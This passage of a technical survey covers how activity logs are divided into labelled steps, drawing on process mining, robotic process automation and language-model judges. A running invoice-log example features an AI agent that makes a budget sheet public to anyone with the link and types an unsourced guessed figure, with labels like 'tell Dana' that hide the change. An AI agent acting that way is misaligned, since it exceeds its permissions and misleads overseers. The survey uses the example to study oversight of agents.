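A measure can take content into account without capturing risk. Ocampo Diaz and Ouyang (2024, *Measuring Cross-Text Cohesion for Segmentation Similarity Scoring*) object that the standard measures ignore what the segments are about. Their example is a news article on homelessness with sections on cities, on states and on an official's resignation. Two groupings that each merge one pair of neighboring sections get the same score, even though one merges more closely related sections. Their own measure penalizes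 a merge less when the wording of the merged parts is related, and it matches human judgments better. It might do worse than the standard measures on the invoice log, because sharing a sheet and writing to a colleague about it are related, so it would probably penalize the merge that hides event 12 less.

### Scores for routines

Research on office routines often asks a different question: did the program find the right set of actions for each kind of work? de Leoni and colleagues use the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of actions two sets share by the number of actions in either:

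Jaccard = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In the invoice log, events 3–7 contain five actions (open a message, download its file, extract the text, open the sheet, type a figure) and events 8–11 contain four of the same five, so the coefficient is 4/5 = 0.80. The score for a whole log is the average similarity between each routine the program found and the reference routine most similar to it. A reference routine that the program never found therefore does not lower the score.

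The coefficient also ignores order, so a routine that typed the figure before extracting it would score 1. They therefore add fitness, a process mining measure of how closely the extracted sequences follow a model of the routine. This requires an existing model, which is realistic for synthetic logs but rare for recordings of real offices.

### Agreement between annotators

A score against a reference means little if two people would have written different references. Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

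kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the share of decisions on which the two annotators agree, and E is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each makes each choice. Suppose one annotator marks the four-step grouping of the invoice log and the other marks the three-step one. They make the same decision at 12 of the 13 gaps between events, so A = 0.92. By chance, both would mark a boundary at a given gap with probability 3/13 × 2/13, and both would leave it blank with probability 10/13 × 11/13, so E = 0.69 and kappa is 0.75.

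That would usually count as good agreement, and the only disagreement is about event 12. With the second annotator's version as the reference, the grouping that hides the sharing change would get an F1 of 1.00 and the four-step grouping would get 0.80.

Fournier and Inkpen argue that no single annotator's division should be treated as the correct one, because annotators work at slightly different granularities. They propose calculating the agreement among several annotators, then recalculating it with the program included as another annotator. If agreement falls, the program is less reliable than the people. They also adapt kappa so that a boundary one position off counts as a partial disagreement, since ordinary kappa counts it as two complete ones.

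Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. Two annotators checked the output of Jiang and colleagues' program on 20 work sessions, making 995 pairs of yes-or-no judgments. They agreed on 85% of the pairs, but kappa was only 0.48 because most answers were "yes", which makes chance agreement likely. The figures imply chance agreement of about 71%. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.79 on the same judgments.

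It also matters when the agreement was measured. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.79 for their action labels. Two researchers reached it on three pilot logs after using their disagreements to refine the instructions, and then one of them annotated the other 27 logs alone. The 0.79 shows that two people can learn to apply the same rules. It is weaker evidence that someone who hadn't worked on the rules would divide the logs in the same places. A program scored on those 27 logs is compared with one person's decisions.

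Researchers can avoid the disagreement by constructing a log whose answer is known, for example by joining unrelated documents or, as Jiang and colleagues did, recordings of different tasks. But the resulting test may be too easy or reward the wrong skill. Ghinassi, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Recent Trends in Linear Text Segmentation* that an early neural system made almost no errors on one widely used set of joined texts. They also warn that a program trained on Wikipedia's section headings may learn to detect a change of author instead of a change of topic. Similarly, a program given spliced recordings could learn to detect a different person's desktop instead of a change of task.

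### Language models as judges

None of these measures covers the labels. Researchers increasingly use language models to check whether labels are accurate. In Jiang and colleagues' evaluation, the model received the task instruction, the activity log and the program's output, and answered questions about each step, such as whether the step's description was faithful to what had happened.

Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, served as judges, in case one of them favored a particular family of models. On the same step descriptions from a simpler rival method, GPT-5.5 accepted 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 68.6%. Both judges ranked the three methods in the same order, so the comparison between methods holds, but the percentage accepted depends heavily on the judge. I would not compare two papers' accuracy figures if they used different models as judges.

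Judges can also reward vagueness. One variant of Jiang and colleagues' program produced 8.6 groups per session, while the full version produced 19.5. GPT-5.5 rated 99.1% of the variant's groups coherent, but only 85.7% of the full version's. Broad groups are easier to get right. For example, "handled the invoices" would be a coherent description of the entire invoice log. Similarly, a judge that checks each label for accuracy could approve "tell Dana" for events 12–14, since the agent did tell Dana, unless it is also asked what the label leaves out.

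### Text similarity and later usefulness

It takes less work to compare the program's label with a human one by the words they share. *Document Summarization with Text Segmentation* (2023) describes ROUGE, a score developed for summaries, as measuring the overlap in short word sequences between a text and a reference. Suppose the reference label for event 12 is "make the sheet public". The wrong label "make the sheet tidy" contains three of its four words, a recall of 0.75. The correct label "open access to anyone with the link" contains only "the", a recall of 0.25. Fixed lists of labels, like those in MAP, avoid this problem but limit what a label can express.

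The remaining option is to skip the reference and test whether the grouping helps with another task. Jiang and colleagues turned their program's output into written instructions, called skills, and measured how often another agent then completed new tasks of the same kind. The agent completed 18.57% of the tasks with these skills, 14.29% with those from the best competing source, and 8.57% with no skill. A good score on one kind of test doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Expert-written skills covered 93.59% of the points on the benchmark's checklist, more than any of the generated ones, but the agent completed only 10.00% of the tasks with them.

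These tests come closest to measuring what people want from a grouping, but each covers only one use. A skill made from the invoice log might include a step that opens the budget sheet to anyone with the link. An agent that followed the skill would still pass a test that checked only whether the totals were right and Dana had been told.

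## Turning low-level events into activities in process mining

Process mining studies how an organization works from the records its software keeps. These records form a log in which each event has a case, an activity and a time. A case is one run of the process, such as one customer's request for compensation, and an activity is a piece of work that people in the organization would recognize, such as "check ticket". A discovery algorithm uses many cases to produce a process model, a diagram of the orders in which the activities can happen. Analysts can also check whether individual cases follow an existing model.

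Many process mining techniques assume that every event corresponds to an activity, which is often false. *Event abstraction in process mining* (van Zelst, Mannhardt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that writes three events, with names like "reg_act_start", each time an employee registers a request. Event abstraction is the process of turning such events into activities. Each execution of an activity corresponds to an intent-level step, and the activity's name is the step's label.

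### Why fine-grained events produce unreadable models

A discovery algorithm typically draws a box for each kind of event and connects the kinds that follow one another. When people can do the work in many orders, almost every box ends up connected to every other. Even ten activities that can happen in any order have 3,628,800 possible sequences. In *From Low-Level Events to Activities*, de Leoni and Dundar (2019) ran such an algorithm on 335,655 events from werk.nl, a Dutch website that helps unemployed people find work, and the resulting model was too tangled to interpret.

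Events that belong to more than one activity also cause trouble. *Event Abstraction for Process Mining using Supervised Learning Techniques* (Tax and Sidorova, 2016) describes a person who alternates between taking medicine and eating. Taking medicine involves the medicine cabinet, the cupboard for dishes and cups, and water. Eating involves the same cupboard, the cutlery drawer and the dishwasher. A standard algorithm run on logs from this simple process produced a model that allowed almost any order of the five events and did not show the alternation. The alternation would have been easy to find if the log had contained only "taking medicine" and "eating".

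According to van Zelst and colleagues, keeping only the most frequent events is not a good solution because the resulting models usually describe the data poorly.

### Seven choices that separate the methods

van Zelst and colleagues reviewed 21 methods and classified them by seven choices.

| Choice | What the 21 methods do |
|---|---|
| Does someone supply knowledge beyond the log? | 14 need it, 7 do not |
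| Can events from different steps be interleaved? | Mixed |
| Is the result one answer or a set of probabilities? | Nearly always one answer |
| Is the input separate events or a continuous signal? | One method takes continuous signals |
| Does the method use more than the order of events? | 8 use times, people or other data; 13 do not |
| Can one kind of event belong to several activities? | 13 allow it, 8 do not |
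| Can a single event belong to several steps? | Almost never |

The last two choices are easy to confuse. A method may allow opening the cupboard to mean eating at some times and taking medicine at others, yet assign each opening to only one of them. Almost all of the 21 methods would have to assign the invoice agent's search to only one of the two invoices.

Methods are usually classified as supervised or unsupervised, but supervision can mean very different kinds of help. Someone may supply labeled examples, a model of the process or just a time limit. Van Zelst and colleagues count de Leoni and Dundar's method as supervised because the user sets a time limit, although it otherwise finds its groups by clustering. Comparing methods by what someone must know before using them is more informative.

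### Learning from annotated events

Tax and Sidorova's method requires a set of cases in which someone has already labeled every event with its activity. From these it trains a conditional random field, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole sequences of labels:

p(y | x) = exp(Σ_t Σ_k λ_k f_k(t, y_{t−1}, y_t, x)) / Z(x)

Here x is the sequence of events and y is one possible sequence of labels. Each f_k is a feature, such as how often a label occurs with the last few events or at this time of day, and training sets its weight λ_k. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the formula includes the previous label, y_{t−1}, the label for opening the cupboard can depend on what the person was doing just before.

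The program then joins consecutive events with the same label into one execution of the activity. This assumes that activities never overlap, and it merges two consecutive executions of the same activity. If the program labeled events 1–11 of the invoice log "enter a total", it would merge the two invoices into one step.

Tax and Sidorova tested the method on a log of sensors in a home, such as motion and door sensors. They treated each day as a case and predicted its labels after training on the other days. To measure similarity, they divided the number of edits needed to turn the predicted sequence of activities into the true one by the length of the longer sequence, then subtracted the result from 1. Average similarity was 0.70 on the home log and 0.97 on a synthetic log from a simulated photocopier. On the photocopier log, the method also correctly labeled all 7,570 events of two kinds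 that belong to two different activities. The home result is probably the better guide to real work, since a simulated machine follows fixed rules.

Annotation takes time and expertise, and privacy or access rules may limit which cases an organization can use. Some events also remain ambiguous. Fazzinga, Flesca and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Abstract Argumentation and Machine Learning*, give an example with six hospital events: contacting the patient, gathering clinical data, taking blood, measuring blood pressure, measuring temperature and inserting a cannula. The first two belong to preparation and the last to pre-surgery, but the process rules allow the temperature measurement to belong to either the hospital stay or pre-surgery.

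One method keeps several possible ways of matching low-level events to activities. A model trained on annotated cases ranks them by probability, and a set of formal rules removes the impossible ones. This is especially useful for monitoring work in progress, because a program that must assign each event to an activity as it arrives cannot use later events to correct earlier assignments. Its errors can accumulate until there is no valid way to match the remaining events.

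### Describing each activity as a pattern

An analyst who knows the work can describe each activity instead of labeling examples of it. Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues, in *From Low-Level Events to Activities*, an earlier paper with the same main title as de Leoni and Dundar's, did this for a digital whiteboard in the observation ward of a Norwegian hospital. Nurses use the whiteboard to manage information about patients, and it also receives signals from the patients' call system. Each activity gets a pattern, a small process model of the events it should produce. Three of the patterns are:

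- Shift: the responsible nurse changes, the new nurse presses a button in the patient's room within 30 minutes, and another press resets the signal when the nurse leaves.
- Alarm: the patient calls, a nurse presses the button in the room within 10 minutes, and another press resets the signal.
- Handover: the responsible nurse changes, without a visit to the patient.

The analyst then states how the patterns can combine. A Shift and an Alarm cannot overlap, because each patient has only one responsible nurse, but a Handover can happen at any time.

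Next, the software aligns the log with the combined patterns. It can leave an event unmatched, or insert a pattern step that has no event in the log. Each deviation adds a penalty, say 1, and the software looks for the alignment with the lowest total. The nine events below come from an artificial example in *Guided Process Discovery* (Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues, 2018), which describes the method more fully.

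| Minute | Event | Matched to |
|---|---|---|
| 122 | Nurse changes | Shift |
| 122 | Button pressed in room | Shift |
| 124 | Signal reset | Shift |
| 185 | Patient calls | First Alarm |
| 194 | Button pressed in room | First Alarm |
| none | Signal reset (inserted) | First Alarm |
| 310 | Patient calls | Second Alarm |
| 311 | Button pressed in room | Second Alarm |
| 312 | Nurse changes | Handover |
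| 315 | Signal reset | Second Alarm |

A change of nurse can be part of either a Shift or a Handover. At minute 122, Shift explains three events with no mismatches. If the change were a Handover, the button press and the reset would need another explanation, and the closest fit is an Alarm with a missing call, which is one mismatch. At minute 312, Handover fits with no mismatches. Shift would produce two, because the reset at minute 315 would then belong to the Shift, leaving the Alarm without a reset and the Shift without a button press. The two changes of nurse therefore get different labels because the events around them differ.

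The total cost is 1, for the missing reset after minute 194. Leaving the call and the button press unmatched would have given a cost of 2. In the new log, the first Alarm runs from minute 185 to minute 194, but that end time is copied from the button press. The method also reports a matching error for each activity, which is the share of its steps that do not match the log properly. The two Alarms have six steps, one of which was inserted, so the error is 1/6 = 0.17.

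The real log had 8,487 cases and about 286,000 events. Aligning it with 18 patterns based on interviews and knowledge of the system took an hour and found 103,027 activity executions. The log's fitness to the patterns was 0.91. The matching errors also helped correct the analysts' assumptions. One of the highest, 0.17, was for a pattern in which a nurse presses the assist button after a patient's alarm, but nurses can also press it without an alarm.

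No reference grouping existed, so the 0.91 does not show that the labels match what the nurses did. The new log had 24,228 Handovers and only 405 Shifts. Mannhardt and colleagues suggest that nurses either do not visit the patient after a shift change or visit without pressing the button. Both cases look the same in the log and are labeled "Handover". If a sequence fits two patterns equally well, the software picks one arbitrarily.

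For the invoice agent, an analyst might write a pattern called "enter a total", in which the agent opens a message, downloads its file, extracts the text and types a figure. Events 8–11 would match it with no mismatches unless the pattern also required the extraction to succeed. Event 12, the permission change, would match nothing, so it would be missing from the new log, which contains only matched activities. The alignment would still mark it as unmatched, and a list of unmatched events would be a good starting point for checking an agent.

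Expert knowledge can come from patterns or from domain ontologies, which are formal descriptions of a field's concepts and how they relate. Klessascheck, Lichtenstein and colleagues (2021) used ontologies to group patient-treatment events from a large US health system in *Domain-Specific Event Abstraction*. With an ontology, analysts don't have to describe every activity themselves, but this only works in fields that have one.

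### Clustering sessions

de Leoni and Dundar's method needs much less knowledge. The user chooses a time limit, and a session ends when no event follows within that limit. If five events occur at times 1, 3, 4, 10 and 13 and the limit is 5, the gap between 4 and 10 divides them into two sessions.

The program then turns each session into a list of numbers, such as how often each kind of event occurred. If the first session contains events a, b and c, and the second contains a and d, they become (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). A clustering algorithm groups sessions with similar numbers, and each group becomes an activity. A person can name the groups using a chart of their most prominent events, or the program can use the name of the most prominent event.

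For werk.nl, the limit was 15 minutes, after which the site logs users out. Each session was described by the time spent on each page, so that three one-minute visits would not outweigh a half-hour one. De Leoni and Dundar compared two clustering algorithms: K-means, which assigns every session to a group, and DBSCAN, which finds dense groups and leaves unusual sessions out. They discovered a process model from 70% of the cases and measured its fitness on the rest. Precision here measures how little a model allows beyond the recorded behavior, which differs from boundary precision.

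| Clustering | Fitness | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| DBSCAN, unusual sessions dropped | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| DBSCAN, unusual sessions added to the nearest group | 0.63 | 0.75 |

de Leoni and Dundar prefer the last version. An employee of the agency that runs the site called its model the most understandable analysis of the site they had seen. But adding unusual sessions to the nearest group gives them the labels of ordinary ones, which is a poor trade for anyone looking for unusual behavior.

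The scores also compare the model with the new log, not with the original events. A program that labeled every session "visit" would produce a model with a single repeated activity and could score perfectly on both measures. So the scores show that the model summarizes the sessions well, but not that the sessions are the right units.

A second test used 44,354 events from a Dutch municipality's building permits and a limit of eight hours, so a session was roughly a day's work on one application. The model's fitness was 0.79, and the software never finished computing its precision. In the new log, an activity named after entering the date of a procedure confirmation appeared in 67% of one employee's cases and 13.7% of everyone else's.

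Sessions suit work with natural breaks, such as visits to a website. An agent might carry out all 14 invoice events without a long pause, in which case the whole run would be one session.

### Mining small patterns from the log

Another approach is to find the patterns automatically. *Unsupervised Event Abstraction using Pattern Abstraction and Local Process Models* (Mannhardt and Tax, 2017) uses local process models, which are small models of frequent behavior that typically cover no more than five kinds of event. A program ranks them by how many events they explain and removes those that largely repeat a higher-ranked one. The rest replace the analyst's patterns in the alignment. The analyst doesn't have to describe the work beforehand, but still has to choose how many patterns to keep and then name them.

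If many runs of the invoice agent looked like the example, the program would probably find the same four actions as in the analyst's "enter a total" pattern, once in events 3, 4, 5 and 7 and again in events 8–11. It would then replace each group with one activity. Mannhardt and Tax keep events that match no pattern, so event 12 would remain in the log, which would shrink from 14 entries to eight.

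The method was tested on five real logs, including logs of traffic fines and of sepsis patients. For a fair comparison, each activity in the discovered model was replaced with its pattern, and the result was compared with the original events. The F-score, the harmonic mean of fitness and precision, improved for three of the five logs. In a log of closed IT problems, precision rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and the F-score from 0.65 to 0.74, but fitness fell from 0.84 to 0.65. The new model was more specific because it allowed less of the recorded behavior. The best number of patterns ranged from one for this log to five for the sepsis log.

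A later benchmark study, *Unsupervised Event Abstraction in a Process Mining Context* (2021), got worse results when it tested local process models and another pattern-mining method with several discovery algorithms. Fitness and precision generally fell, and the discovered models became only slightly simpler, although local process models seemed to improve precision with one of the algorithms. Van Zelst and colleagues note that a frequent pattern does not necessarily correspond to a real activity.

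### Language models on sensor data

Language models can draw on general knowledge instead of annotated cases or patterns. Shirali, Fani Sani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based event abstraction and integration for IoT-sourced logs*, used GPT-4 on 146 days of sensor data from the home of a 60-year-old woman who lived alone. Each time a sensor changed, the model received the states of all the sensors before and after the change, an explanation of the sensors, a list of possible activities and a few examples. It then chose an activity or "none".

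GPT-4's accuracy was 0.81 on home sensor data, 0.97 on smartphone use and 0.92 on sleep data from a wristband. The home sensors were the hardest, with 21 possible labels. In all three sources, the model did worst when the right answer was "none", often naming an activity such as watching television instead. The reference labels came from experts' rules, corrected by hand, so the figures measure agreement with those rules. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 and would probably do better, but it is still worth testing any model that labels an agent's log for the tendency to find a purpose in meaningless events.

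Shirali and colleagues also had GPT-4 merge the three sources into one log. For this test they gave it the correct labels instead of its own, so the result does not show how well the whole procedure works. The reference log had 17,165 events. The model produced 15,420, of which 12,741 were correct. Many of the missing events came from merging repeated activities, such as several uses of the phone in a row.

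*IoT Miner* (Brzychczy, Jessen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model only to name groups that a clustering algorithm has already made. The data came from a loading machine that repeatedly loads, hauls and dumps rock in an underground oil shale mine. The algorithm divided readings of five engine signals, such as speed and fuel rate, into six groups, and GPT-4 named each group from its statistics.

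Brzychczy and colleagues compared three prompts, running each 60 times. One gave only the basic task, another added example activities and told the model to avoid ambiguous names, and the most detailed also explained the machine's working cycle and how to read the signals. More detailed prompts led to more accurate and consistent names, while the basic prompt produced many different names for the same groups. The language model reduces the need for an expert to name the groups, but someone still has to explain how the machine works. The model also cannot repair the groups, so if the clustering has put hauling and dumping together, no single name will be right.

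### How a wrong abstraction changes the process

Grouping errors carry over into the process model, which can then show paths that nobody took. Suppose one patient is admitted, has a Shift and is discharged, while another has an Alarm, then a Handover, and is transferred to another ward. If the abstraction labels both the Shift and the Handover "change of nurse", the two cases share a middle activity. An algorithm that records only which activity directly follows which will then also allow paths from admission to transfer and from alarm to discharge, which neither patient took.

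How an analyst divides the log into cases can have a similar effect. Tax and Sidorova cut their home log at midnight, so the discovered model begins with going to bed on days when the person had stayed up past midnight.

Abstraction can also hide paths that people took. If the hospital's analyst had forgotten the Handover pattern, the optimal alignment would leave the change of nurse at minute 312 unmatched, and the model would not show that patients sometimes get a new nurse in the middle of an alarm. Inserted steps can also hide violations. If the hospital required nurses to reset every alarm, the first Alarm would pass a check of the new log, although the original log has no reset.

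In *Guided Process Discovery*, Mannhardt and colleagues add a check for such problems. They replace each activity in the discovered model with its pattern, as in the test of local process models, and align the result with the original log. The unmatched change of nurse and the inserted reset would both show up as deviations from the original events. The check would not expose a wrong label on events that fit their pattern. For example, if the "enter a total" pattern did not require the extraction to succeed, the agent's guess of 950 would pass as a normal entry.

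## Finding repeated routines in recordings of office work

Robotic process automation uses software robots that operate applications as a person would, by selecting cells, filling in fields and clicking buttons. It suits repetitive work such as copying records from a spreadsheet into a web form. Before a company can automate a routine, someone has to find it, usually an analyst who interviews employees and watches them work. This is expensive in a large organization because its routines are scattered.

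Recording employees is an alternative, but a recorded session is one undivided sequence of events. It might contain forty executions of one routine, ten of another and many events that belong to neither. Most earlier programs for finding routines required either a log that someone had already divided into executions or a user to name the event that starts each one.

### Cutting where the routine restarts

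Leno, Augusto and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Candidate Routines for Robotic Process Automation From Unsegmented UI Logs*, use repetition to find the boundaries between executions of a routine. When someone fills in the same form many times, the event that opens the form recurs, and the event just before each recurrence is probably the end of the previous execution.

Suppose an employee enters three expense claims and sends a chat message in the middle of the second one.

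| No. | Event | Normalized event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Click "New claim" | New |
| 2 | Type "Ana" in the name field | Name |
| 3 | Type "84" in the amount field | Amount |
| 4 | Click "Submit" | Submit |
| 5 | Click "New claim" | New |
| 6 | Type "Ben" in the name field | Name |
| 7 | Send a chat message | Chat |
| 8 | Type "120" in the amount field | Amount |
| 9 | Click "Submit" | Submit |
| 10 | Click "New claim" | New |
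| 11 | Type "Chloe" in the name field | Name |
| 12 | Type "35" in the amount field | Amount |
| 13 | Click "Submit" | Submit |

The program starts by removing events that had no lasting effect. The rules that Leno and colleagues published in 2021 delete selections of cells and fields, copies the worker never pasted, and entries the worker overwrote before using them. None of these rules applies to the example.

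It then normalizes the events, as in the last column, by removing the data values and keeping the context, such as the application and the field, so typing "Ana" and typing "Ben" into the same field become the same event. An analyst decides which attributes count as context.

Next, the program draws a graph with one node for each distinct normalized event and an arrow wherever one event directly followed another. The 13 events produce five nodes and six arrows:

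- New → Name
- Name → Amount
- Name → Chat
- Chat → Amount
- Amount → Submit
- Submit → New

To find loops, the program looks for sets of nodes that can all reach one another. Here, all five nodes form one such set. Within the set, the program looks for a node that every path from the start of the log must pass through, which is New. The arrow from Submit back to New marks where the routine restarts. The program removes this arrow and searches the rest of the graph for smaller loops, which would exist if the employee had filled in the fields in varying orders.

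The program then reads the log from the beginning, starting a stretch at each New and ending it at the next Submit. This gives three stretches, events 1–4, 5–9 and 10–13. The chat message is inside the second stretch, so the program keeps it for now. If the employee had sent it between two claims, the program would have discarded it as noise.

The last stage mines the stretches for frequent patterns. A pattern is a sequence of events that occurs in the same order in several stretches, with gaps allowed, and its support is the share of stretches that contain it. New, Name, Amount, Submit has a support of 3/3, and the version with the chat message has 1/3. With a minimum support of one half, the method keeps only the four-event routine. Leno and colleagues set the minimum at 0.1 in their experiments, which would also keep the version with the chat message. If the employee had entered fifty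 claims and been interrupted once, that version's support would be 0.02, below both minimums, and the method would drop it. The method uses frequency to distinguish routines from interruptions, so it needs many executions.

Several overlapping patterns can pass the minimum, so the program picks the best one, removes its occurrences and mines again. Choosing the most frequent pattern works badly, because a fragment of a routine occurs at least as often as the whole. On a synthetic log with 36 variants, choosing by frequency produced routines with an average of 1.67 events and a Jaccard coefficient of 0.206. Choosing by cohesion, which is a pattern's length minus its typical number of gaps, produced routines with an average of 7.5 events and a coefficient of 0.910.

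### Test results for the loop method

Leno and colleagues scored each stretch by its edit distance from the closest true execution, divided by the longer of the two lengths. The measure is like Tax and Sidorova's, except that 0 is perfect. In the example, events 5–9 need one deletion, so they score 1/5 = 0.20.

| Log | Executions | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nine synthetic logs, generated from formal models | 100 to 2,000 each | 0.000 |
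| Student records, simulated by a researcher | 50 | 0.059 |
| Reimbursements, simulated by a researcher | 50 | 0.095 |
| Both simulated tasks, one after the other | 100 | 0.078 |
| Both simulated tasks, alternating | 100 | 0.331 |

The perfect scores come from noise-free logs in which each routine always starts with the same event. In the alternating log, the program found 50 stretches instead of 100. A reimbursement always followed each student record, so the graph had a single loop containing both. The score understates this failure, because a program that merged every pair of executions would get almost exactly the reported score. An average student record has 31 events and an average reimbursement 62, so removing the student record from a merged stretch takes 31 changes out of 93 events, or 0.33.

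Two real logs came from University of Melbourne employees processing scholarship applications, and neither had a reference grouping. The program found five routines in one employee's log of 693 events, and the employee confirmed that they matched the work. It found no correct routine in the other log, which had 509 events, because that employee kept switching between worksheets just to look at them. These switches added arrows to the graph that were unrelated to the routine.

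In 2021, Leno and colleagues added a test of whether a robot could carry out each routine. For every entry in a form, the program looks for a function that computes the value from data the worker copied earlier or from other fields. For example, it can learn to label students from Australia "Domestic" and those from Germany "International". If it finds no function, it marks the entry as one that a robot cannot make. On the eleven logs with known answers, the F-score for these judgments ranged from 0.841 to 1.000.

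This test is close to what someone checking the invoice agent would want, since the 950 has no source. But the program only traces copied and pasted values, so a figure that someone read correctly from the screen and typed would also appear to have no source.

### Shared actions and interleaved routines

*Exploring the Challenge of Automated Segmentation in Robotic Process Automation*, by Agostinelli, Marrella and Mecella, describes ten variants of the problem, using an example from a university department. In one routine, an employee copies a travel request from an emailed spreadsheet into a web form. In another, the employee approves or rejects insurance for a private car. Both routines share their first action, opening an email. A single login to the mail program may also serve every execution of both routines, just as a single search served both invoices.

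The variants differ in whether routines share actions and in what is interleaved. The table shows how Agostinelli and colleagues rate the loop method and their own alignment method.

| Log contains | Nothing interleaved | Executions of the same routine interleaved | Different routines interleaved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One routine | Both methods work | Both work | n/a | n/a |
| Several routines, no shared actions | Both work | Alignment works, loops partly | Alignment works, loops partly | Alignment works, loops partly |
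| Several routines, shared actions | Alignment partly | Alignment partly | Neither | Neither |

The ratings are based on what each method's own paper reported. The loop method's rating for interleaved executions of a single routine looks too high, since Leno and colleagues designed the method for executions that follow one another.

Agostinelli, Marrella and Mecella, in *Automated Segmentation of User Interface Logs*, use trace alignment, the technique for matching a log to a model that Mannhardt and colleagues applied to hospital events. An analyst first draws a model of each routine, including choices and repetitions. For each model, the program then does the following:

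1. Copy the log and delete every event that the model does not contain.
2. Align the remaining events with the model and keep only the ones that match.
3. Check whether the matched events form a complete execution. If they do, save them as one.
4. Remove the matched events and repeat until nothing matches.

Given a model of the expense claim (New, Name, Amount, Submit), the program removes the chat message in the first stage, whether it came during a claim or between two. It can then extract the three claims one by one. The program starts again from the full log for each model, so a single login can appear in both an execution of the travel routine and an execution of the insurance routine. Within one routine, only the first execution includes the login.

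Agostinelli and colleagues acknowledge that the program may assign a shared action to the wrong execution when different routines are interleaved. Counting deviations also leaves some boundaries undecided. For example, events 1, 6, 8 and 13 fit the expense model as well as events 1–4 do, so the result depends on how the software breaks ties. If part of a routine can repeat, as copying and pasting can in the travel routine, joining two executions may match more events than separating them. The chapter demonstrates the method on an example but reports no measured score.

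The method's main drawback is that it needs a model of the routines, and companies record logs partly because nobody has described those routines. The model can also make the program miss valid but rare ways of doing the work.

### Recognizing tasks as events arrive

*Recognizing task-level events from user interaction data* (Rebmann and van der Aa, 2024) relies on clues that do not require a model. In the paper, a "task" is one execution of a routine, such as creating one order. In its example, an employee logs in to a web application, creates order O007501, then reads a change request and edits order O008102 twice.

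The program first looks for words that signal completion, such as "ok", "submit", "send" and "save", and ends a chunk of events at each one. The example has four chunks: logging in, creating the order, the first edit and the second edit. The program places a boundary between two neighboring chunks only if all of these conditions hold:

- Their events have rarely occurred together so far.
- The last two events of one and the first two of the next share no data value.
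- The earlier chunk is not overhead, such as logging in.
- The earlier chunk has not always led to the same next chunk.

The login therefore joins the creation of the order, and the two edits stay together because both concern O008102. Only the boundary between the two orders remains. The program then clusters the tasks by the events they contain and labels each cluster with its most distinctive words, such as "Create order".

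This works on a live stream because the program needs only running counts and a short buffer, which held 250 events in the experiments. It used less than 1% of the memory needed to store all the events. Each operation took at most about 150 milliseconds, while users paused for more than 2.5 seconds on average between events. But the program cannot decide whether a chunk ends a task until the next chunk is complete, so a person using it to watch an agent would always see the latest task late.

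No public log contained several kinds of task with known boundaries, so Rebmann and van der Aa shuffled executions from eight single-task logs into three test logs. The first two mix office tasks such as entering student records, and the third contains tasks that create objects in SAP, a business software system. The table gives the number of tasks found and the average edit distance. The loop method's results are for stored logs. Rebmann and van der Aa's method placed the same boundaries on stored logs as on live streams.

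| Test log | True number of tasks | Rebmann and van der Aa | Loop method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (6,114 events) | 200 | 202 found, 0.04 | 50 found, 0.35 |
| 2 (9,054 events) | 240 | 241 found, 0.05 | 101 found, 0.26 |
| 3 (1,386 events) | 120 | 132 found, 0.17 | 90 found, 0.48 |

A version of the loop method adapted to streams also found 202 tasks in the first log, which was the right number, but its edit distance of 0.83 shows that the contents of those tasks were mostly wrong. A plausible number of steps is therefore weak evidence that a grouping is good.

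The extra clues matter for different logs. Removing the rule about overhead raised the distance on the first log from 0.04 to 0.35, and removing the comparison of data values raised it on the third from 0.17 to 0.27. The eight original logs each contain a single kind of task. The loop method was better on three of them, with no errors, and worse on the other five.

These results show how well the method finds task boundaries, sorts tasks into types and identifies objects such as orders, but not how good its labels are. All three test logs consist of complete tasks placed end to end, which matches the method's assumption that people finish one task before starting another. Rebmann and van der Aa acknowledge that office workers often switch between tasks.

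### Adding noise to the logs

de Leoni and colleagues ask the user to name the actions that complete a routine, such as clicking "Submit", and divide the log after each one. The program then clusters the executions by their action counts, much as de Leoni and Dundar clustered sessions, so that a discovery algorithm can work out the order of the actions in each routine.

They tested it on the nine synthetic logs from Leno and colleagues, with noise added. At noise level l, the procedure takes each action in turn and keeps it with probability 1 − l, deletes it with probability l/2, or inserts a random action before it with probability l/2 and tries again. It therefore eventually deletes each action with probability (l/2)/(1 − l/2). At the highest level, 0.4, it deletes a quarter of the actions and adds about one random action for every four original ones. They repeated the test ten times for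 each log and noise level.

The clustering method had a higher Jaccard coefficient than its rivals at every noise level. Its fitness was also generally higher, although the margin narrowed as noise increased. Noise would lower fitness somewhat even if the executions were sorted perfectly, because random changes make them fit their model less well. Of the three clustering algorithms, K-means was the most robust to noise, while DBSCAN and a variant of it were better on clean logs.

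The loop method and an interactive method by Agostinelli, Leotta and Marrella produce sets of actions, so de Leoni and colleagues had to assign each execution to the most similar set. That put the older methods at a disadvantage, because many sets received no executions. Without noise, 89% of the interactive method's routines were empty, as were between 13% and 70% of the loop method's, depending on how it chose patterns. But the fitness score favors these methods, because it leaves out empty routines.

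Random noise is also a rough approximation of human error. Someone who pastes into the wrong field usually notices, deletes the text and pastes it again, which adds a group of related events rather than isolated random ones.

A second test used a company's log with 11 kinds of routine. The clustering method's fitness was nearly perfect, while the 2023 version of Rebmann and van der Aa's method put every execution into a single routine. The log was unusually well suited to a method that divides at completion actions, because every finished execution ended with a special event. Filtering had also reduced 13,001 executions to 6,142, mainly by removing those in which the user closed the window before finishing.

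### Work that does not repeat

These methods all rely on repetition in some way. The loop method needs the same starting event to recur, and clustering needs similar executions to compare. Trace alignment can extract a single execution, but it needs a model of the work, and an analyst would rarely draw one for work that happens only once. Rebmann and van der Aa's counts of which events occur together depend on repetition, though their completion words do not.

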